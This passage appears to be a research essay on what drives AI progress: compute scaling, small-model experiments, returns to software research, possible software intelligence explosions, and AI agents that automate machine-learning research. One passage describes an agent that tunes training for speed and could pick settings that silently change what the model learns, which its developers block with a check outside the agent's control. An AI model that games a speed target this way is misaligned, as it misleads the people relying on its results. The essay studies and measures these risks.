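Whether that is worthwhile depends on how useful a lower loss is. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With the same exponent, a 70-fold increase removes only about 35% of the reducible loss, yet users could easily see the improvement. However, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will let developers with small budgets approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' compute grows exponentially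 faster.

Diminishing returns to compute also make other kinds of work more valuable to large laboratories. A laboratory about to spend another $500 million to double the compute in its training run could get the same result from any improvement with a compute multiplier of 2, so it should be willing to pay almost $500 million for one. This is a better argument for research than the claim that scaling has stopped working, because it holds even if scaling works exactly as the power laws predict.

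Buying more compute also takes time. Epoch AI expects growth in training compute to slow as projects take longer and investors wait to see returns before they pay for the next step. In another analysis, Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, and that the build-out would have to speed up further for scaling to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in compute commitments for Anthropic alone. However, laboratories can train larger models without new data centres if they can move compute away from experiments. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI argued that the growth in research compute since then left room for much larger runs.

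### Testing ideas without a large budget

If good ideas take little compute to find, universities and small companies can compete. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta or DeepSeek had used in their open models, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half used no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Sutskever makes the same argument, recalling that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs.

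An innovation can take few operations to develop and still need a lot of hardware. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed only a short test. But one of these, ZeRO, which divides the data that an optimizer stores among many chips, needed hardware with a combined speed of about 50 H100s. One machine is enough for a university to test a new activation function, but not to find out how to keep thousands of chips busy.

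Experiments are also getting more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 million on H100s at the price and utilization assumed above for the transformer. Part of this growth may be avoidable. Researchers use the compute they have, and Barnett expects that with less they would run smaller experiments and stop them earlier.

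More importantly, these figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Patel raised this objection in the interview, pointing out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it with more and more compute. A company with fifty ideas therefore needs a way to tell which is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that SSI has enough compute to prove its ideas, and that its larger rivals spend much of theirs on customers and products.

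The difficulty is worst for ideas whose benefit changes with scale. In this invented example, idea A's multiplier grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, while idea B's shrinks by about 11%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier of idea A | Multiplier of idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 10^20 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| 10^22 | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| 10^25 | 4.01 | 0.63 |

A laboratory that tests everything at 10^18 FLOP would adopt B and reject A, even though A would reduce the compute needed for its largest runs by three quarters and B would increase it by more than half.

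In principle, two small tests could reveal the trend. The multiplier of A would be 0.64 at 10^17 FLOP, so it is already improving. But at a typical loss for models of this size, the change from 0.64 to 0.80 shifts the loss by only about 0.03. By the formula from *ArchSpace*, a learning rate four times too high or too low can add 0.045 to the loss, which is enough to hide the trend.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that better tuning can solve much of this problem. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they chose the best of 4 or 16 configurations at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

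Small models need this much tuning because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need 37 random attempts at the smaller size for a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration that good, and 10 at the larger. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is generous, because at four characters per token it equals almost 0.3 in loss, far more than most refinements gain.

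Lourie and colleagues then tested their approach on where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Their experiments on small models reproduced the accepted answer, that normalizing before each block works better as models grow. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and an unfamiliar idea would be a harder test. They also warn that small errors add up when extrapolating exact losses, and that experiments on data probably need different methods.

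### Choices for laboratories, universities and funders

Only large laboratories can test an idea at several scales and then try it in a real run. Only they can measure what more effort on each kind of work would return to them, for example by moving a few people from one kind to another and comparing what each group saves. If the case for data and engineering is right, they should pay and promote the people who do that work on the same terms as those who invent architectures. If ideas are scarcer, they should free some researchers from launch deadlines and test a few ideas at larger scale even when the small tests look poor, provided the results improve as the models grow.

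Laboratories may still spend too little on ideas, because rivals can copy those ideas. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. But if followers can learn cheaply from leaders, the leaders get only part of the benefit of what they discover. They can keep more of it by publishing less, but then other researchers have to repeat their work.

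Universities are in a weak position if compute or large-scale engineering matters most. Hooker writes that the growth in compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress". In a 2026 talk, *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, she said she hoped that automating training recipes and finding other uses for compute would let more people take part. Trying to match industry salaries is unlikely to help universities, and *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* advises against it, recommending a broad scientific community in which junior researchers can also do well.

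Careful work on small models suits universities well. The smallest models in the experiments by Lourie's team train in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 configurations costs at most about $500. Building public datasets is another good use of academic effort, since companies have little reason to release theirs and a better public corpus saves compute for everyone who uses it. But unless universities reward such work in hiring and promotion, their researchers will have the same reasons to avoid it as the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed.

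Funders can afford to back many unlikely ideas at once and to pay for the tests between a promising small experiment and a commercial training run. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization. Training a new method and its baseline at three learning rates each would take six such runs and cost about $84,000. With $1 million for compute, a funder could test about a dozen ideas at ten thousand times the scale at which idea A looked like a failure.

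## What automated engineering would mean for the pace of progress

If engineering and data work drive most AI progress, AI that does this work should speed up progress, unless compute or outside data is the limit. Suppose a research project takes 60 hours of engineering and 40 hours of choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even instant engineering would make it only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 hours remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

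The calculation assumes that every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. That fits a new architecture, which someone has to think of, program and test, but it fits less well when engineering alone can produce improvements, such as a better data filter or a faster kernel. If such improvements supplied 60% of each year's progress on a log scale, and AI made them arrive ten times as fast while the other 40% continued at its current rate, overall progress would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 = 6.4 times as fast.

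| Speed-up of engineering | Overall, if every project needs both | Overall, if engineering adds gains on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 60 |

The last column is far too optimistic for large speed-ups, since people tend to find the easiest improvements first and every test uses compute. But the two columns show that even if engineering and data account for a large share of past progress, automating them would have a powerful effect only if that work can go ahead without the other sources of progress.

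### Research that speeds itself up

Automated engineering could also accelerate itself. Better software makes AI more capable or lets the same chips run more copies of it, and these AIs then improve the software again. Researchers call runaway progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion, because it would happen with little growth in compute.

Whether progress accelerates in this way depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho defines r by what happens when cumulative research effort doubles. If compute efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. In general, efficiency is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research effort so far. If AI does all the research, and does it faster in proportion to its efficiency, then

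dR/dt = k × R^r

where k is a constant. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 |

Above 1, every step is faster than the last. Below 1, the feedback still helps, but the steps get slower.

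Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency has doubled by the number of times cumulative research effort has doubled over the same period. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Ho says they rely on software progress of 3-fold a year, a figure Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have criticized as too low. Ho's own guess is now about 10-fold, which Ho thinks should raise the estimates of r several-fold. But r depends on the logarithm of yearly progress, and ln 10 is only 2.1 times ln 3, so the estimates would only about double. They would rise even less if progress sped up only recently, a possibility Ho raises.

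The retraining experiments lower the estimate. If much of the measured gain came from running a few old ideas with more compute, that gain did not come from more research effort and would stop if compute stopped growing. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a Forethought analysis from September 2026, suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table, and Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

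The two corrections almost cancel (2.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1.05), but both numbers are uncertain. The factor of one half is close to what the first version of the retraining curves implies, and in that version most of the progress that remains at constant compute comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without another switch of that size, the reduction would be much larger. Ho considers the net effect unclear, but after studying the evidence thinks an explosion is less likely than before. Ho gives a probability of about 15% to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

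### Replies on scale and data

Scale dependence could also raise the estimate. In notes on the subject, Forethought compares two pictures of research. In one, researchers draw improvements from a fixed pool, and more compute only lets them run more tests. In the other, each increase in compute opens a new pool of ideas that were useless at smaller scales. If the second picture is right, the rate of discovery in past pools is weak evidence about the next one, and an explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might yield many algorithms that would have been useless at 10^27.

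Larger experiments would also make good ideas easier to recognize. In Forethought's example, someone in a world that never discovered the transformer builds a very bad one in 2026. They would still notice its advantage, because it might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. This is a good reason to be less certain about r, but it isn't evidence that r is high, since nobody knows what the unopened pools contain. It more clearly implies that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than a steady threefold yearly saving suggests, and that holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well.

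Outside data is the other possible limit. Developers have improved their data mostly by selecting good human text and paying experts for more, and neither method yields data much better than what people can produce. Forethought calls this level the human-quality ceiling in its September analysis. To get past it, AI would have to construct better examples itself. That is harder than filtering but not impossible, because writing a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

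The analysis also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a successor, no such material will exist, and AI may do worse research on the new design than on existing ones. Developers could have AI write many varied examples, or find methods that learn from fewer examples, but both take effort.

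Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It reasons that they slow progress by about the same proportion at every stage, which reduces k in the formula above but doesn't change r. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the doubling times in the first row of the table become 18, 15.7, 13.6 and 11.9 months, so they still get shorter.

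This argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If data gets harder to improve the further it rises above human level, r falls. Past estimates of r may also largely measure how quickly people could extract good text that already existed, which is a bigger problem if more of past progress came from data. Forethought's best reply is that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, and that software progress in those fields may not have slowed.

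The quantity of data seems less of a problem, since software progress by definition reduces the compute and data needed for the same result, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. A data shortage could matter more before any explosion starts. Models can learn from plenty of code, but few records show how good researchers decide what to do, so developers may have to build training data for each part of AI research before AI can take it over.

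Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that many past improvements to pretraining data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by testing, which is a reason to expect faster progress. They could change a filter, train a small model, compare the scores and repeat. The experiments on pretraining data support this, since results from models with 150 million parameters usually predicted which of two corpora would be better for a model with 1 billion. A run of 10^19 FLOP would take one H100 about seven hours at 40% utilization and cost about $14 at $2 an hour. Ten thousand such runs would cost $140,000, which is little for a large laboratory, but designing and analysing them would keep a human team busy for years.

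Agents that try thousands of data filters against the same benchmarks will find the ones that fit those benchmarks best, which may not be the best for other tasks. Tests on small models also favour stricter filtering than large models need. Someone would still have to check the chosen filters on different tasks and at larger scale, where each test takes much more compute.

### What AI agents do now

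In 2025 AI agents were still poor at reproducing known improvements. For Meta's speedrun benchmark, Zhao and colleagues set agents 19 tasks. In each, they gave the agent the code behind one human record for training speed and asked it to match the next record. They scored agents by the share of the human speed-up they recovered. For example, if the next record cut training from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that cut it to 9 would score 50%. Agents based on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the change required.

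A year later, agents were setting records. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, and Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

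The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Claude's best entry relied on methods that human contestants had published, including one that Claude found only because staff had restarted the agent. Like human researchers, the agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, and so may have dropped ideas that would have worked. They tended to add components and rarely tried removing old ones, and Codex ended some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. In one run, Claude was idle for about 22 hours after stopping to ask for directions.

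Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs with 18 newer and older models. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap with 2,726 steps. It had closed 41% after one day and needed more than a week for the rest. The runner-up, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%.

Systems work suits agents even better, because a short run shows whether a change makes training faster. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses to tune how a training job divides a model among chips, uses memory and overlaps communication with computation. The agent made Amazon's expert-tuned jobs 1.7 times as fast on average, and one of them 3.9 times as fast. It sped up four of NVIDIA's benchmark configurations, which were probably better tuned to begin with, by 7 to 26%. The largest speedup on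 a public configuration was 2.6-fold, on a job whose utilization rose from only 3.2% to 8.5%.

Tuning of this kind quickly saves more GPU time than it uses. On one 70-billion-parameter model, the agent used 133 GPU-hours and raised speed by 26%, which cuts the GPU time of later training by 21%. The savings therefore exceed those 133 GPU-hours on any job that would otherwise take more than about 640 GPU-hours, or ten hours on the 64 GPUs involved.

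Speed is a risky goal for an agent, though, because some settings make training faster by changing what the model learns. For example, one option for mixture-of-experts models drops tokens when an expert is full. Fan's team therefore added a check that the agent can't control, which blocks settings known to alter training and compares the loss at the first step. They acknowledge that subtler faults can pass this check.

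Agents are weaker at deciding what to try. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose changes to training recipes, then trained a language model with each change. On ordinary language models, 52.5% of the proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol made the result worse. The paper then used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter model to make better proposals. Its average gain was 2.6 times that of GPT-6-sol, but 39% of its proposals still made the result worse.

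Compute was the main obstacle to teaching research judgement. Lin's team calculated that testing every proposal would take 25,600 training runs of about 45 GPU-hours each, or 1.15 million GPU-hours. They had another language model predict most of the results instead. To correct its errors, they regularly ran some of the proposals it rated highest. Without these corrections, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Training can therefore improve research judgement, but it still requires real experiments.

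Claude's judgement has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If that continues, the 40 hours in the opening example will shrink too, and halving them would raise the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8.

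### More code and faster progress

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside an AI company. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes a securities filing. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

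Claude's share of research is smaller. It led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from practically none in February, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close direction. Anthropic will publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

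Model progress has sped up far less than AI's share of the coding might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold, although Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI's help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

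A 45-fold increase in code is compatible with a twofold increase in progress. By Amdahl's law, making coding 45 times faster would double the pace of research if coding had taken 51% of the time. But the figures cover different periods, and lines of code are a poor measure of work done. An agent may write a long program where an engineer would have written a short one, or build tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. The comparison mostly shows that other parts of research now limit how fast it proceeds.

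*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. For effective compute, this means squaring the yearly multiplier, so a baseline of 3-fold growth a year would become 9-fold. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' output, which could speed up progress by less if improvements get harder to find. It also requires that automation, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

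The evidence on whether progress has met that standard is borderline. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted August report that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, and thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. It had already admitted that it failed to identify an earlier acceleration until after it happened.

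Outsiders can't tell from what Anthropic has released how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks show what models can do but don't measure this speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

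With better data, researchers could distinguish AI's contribution to progress from that of growth in compute and staff. A laboratory could measure the compute multiplier of every improvement it adopts, at a fixed scale and against a well-tuned baseline, and publish the monthly total alongside its staff numbers and experiment compute. If the total grew much faster than those inputs could explain, AI would be the likely cause. The laboratory could also randomly assign comparable projects to teams with either the newest AI tools or last year's, and compare how long each team takes to find an improvement that still works when tested at larger scale.

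A laboratory would need both the random trial, to measure productivity, and the monthly totals, to measure progress. Neither would give an immediate warning, because an improvement counts only after a training run has confirmed it. Because of this delay, Anthropic's policy lets the company act on forecasts. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes the data behind it.
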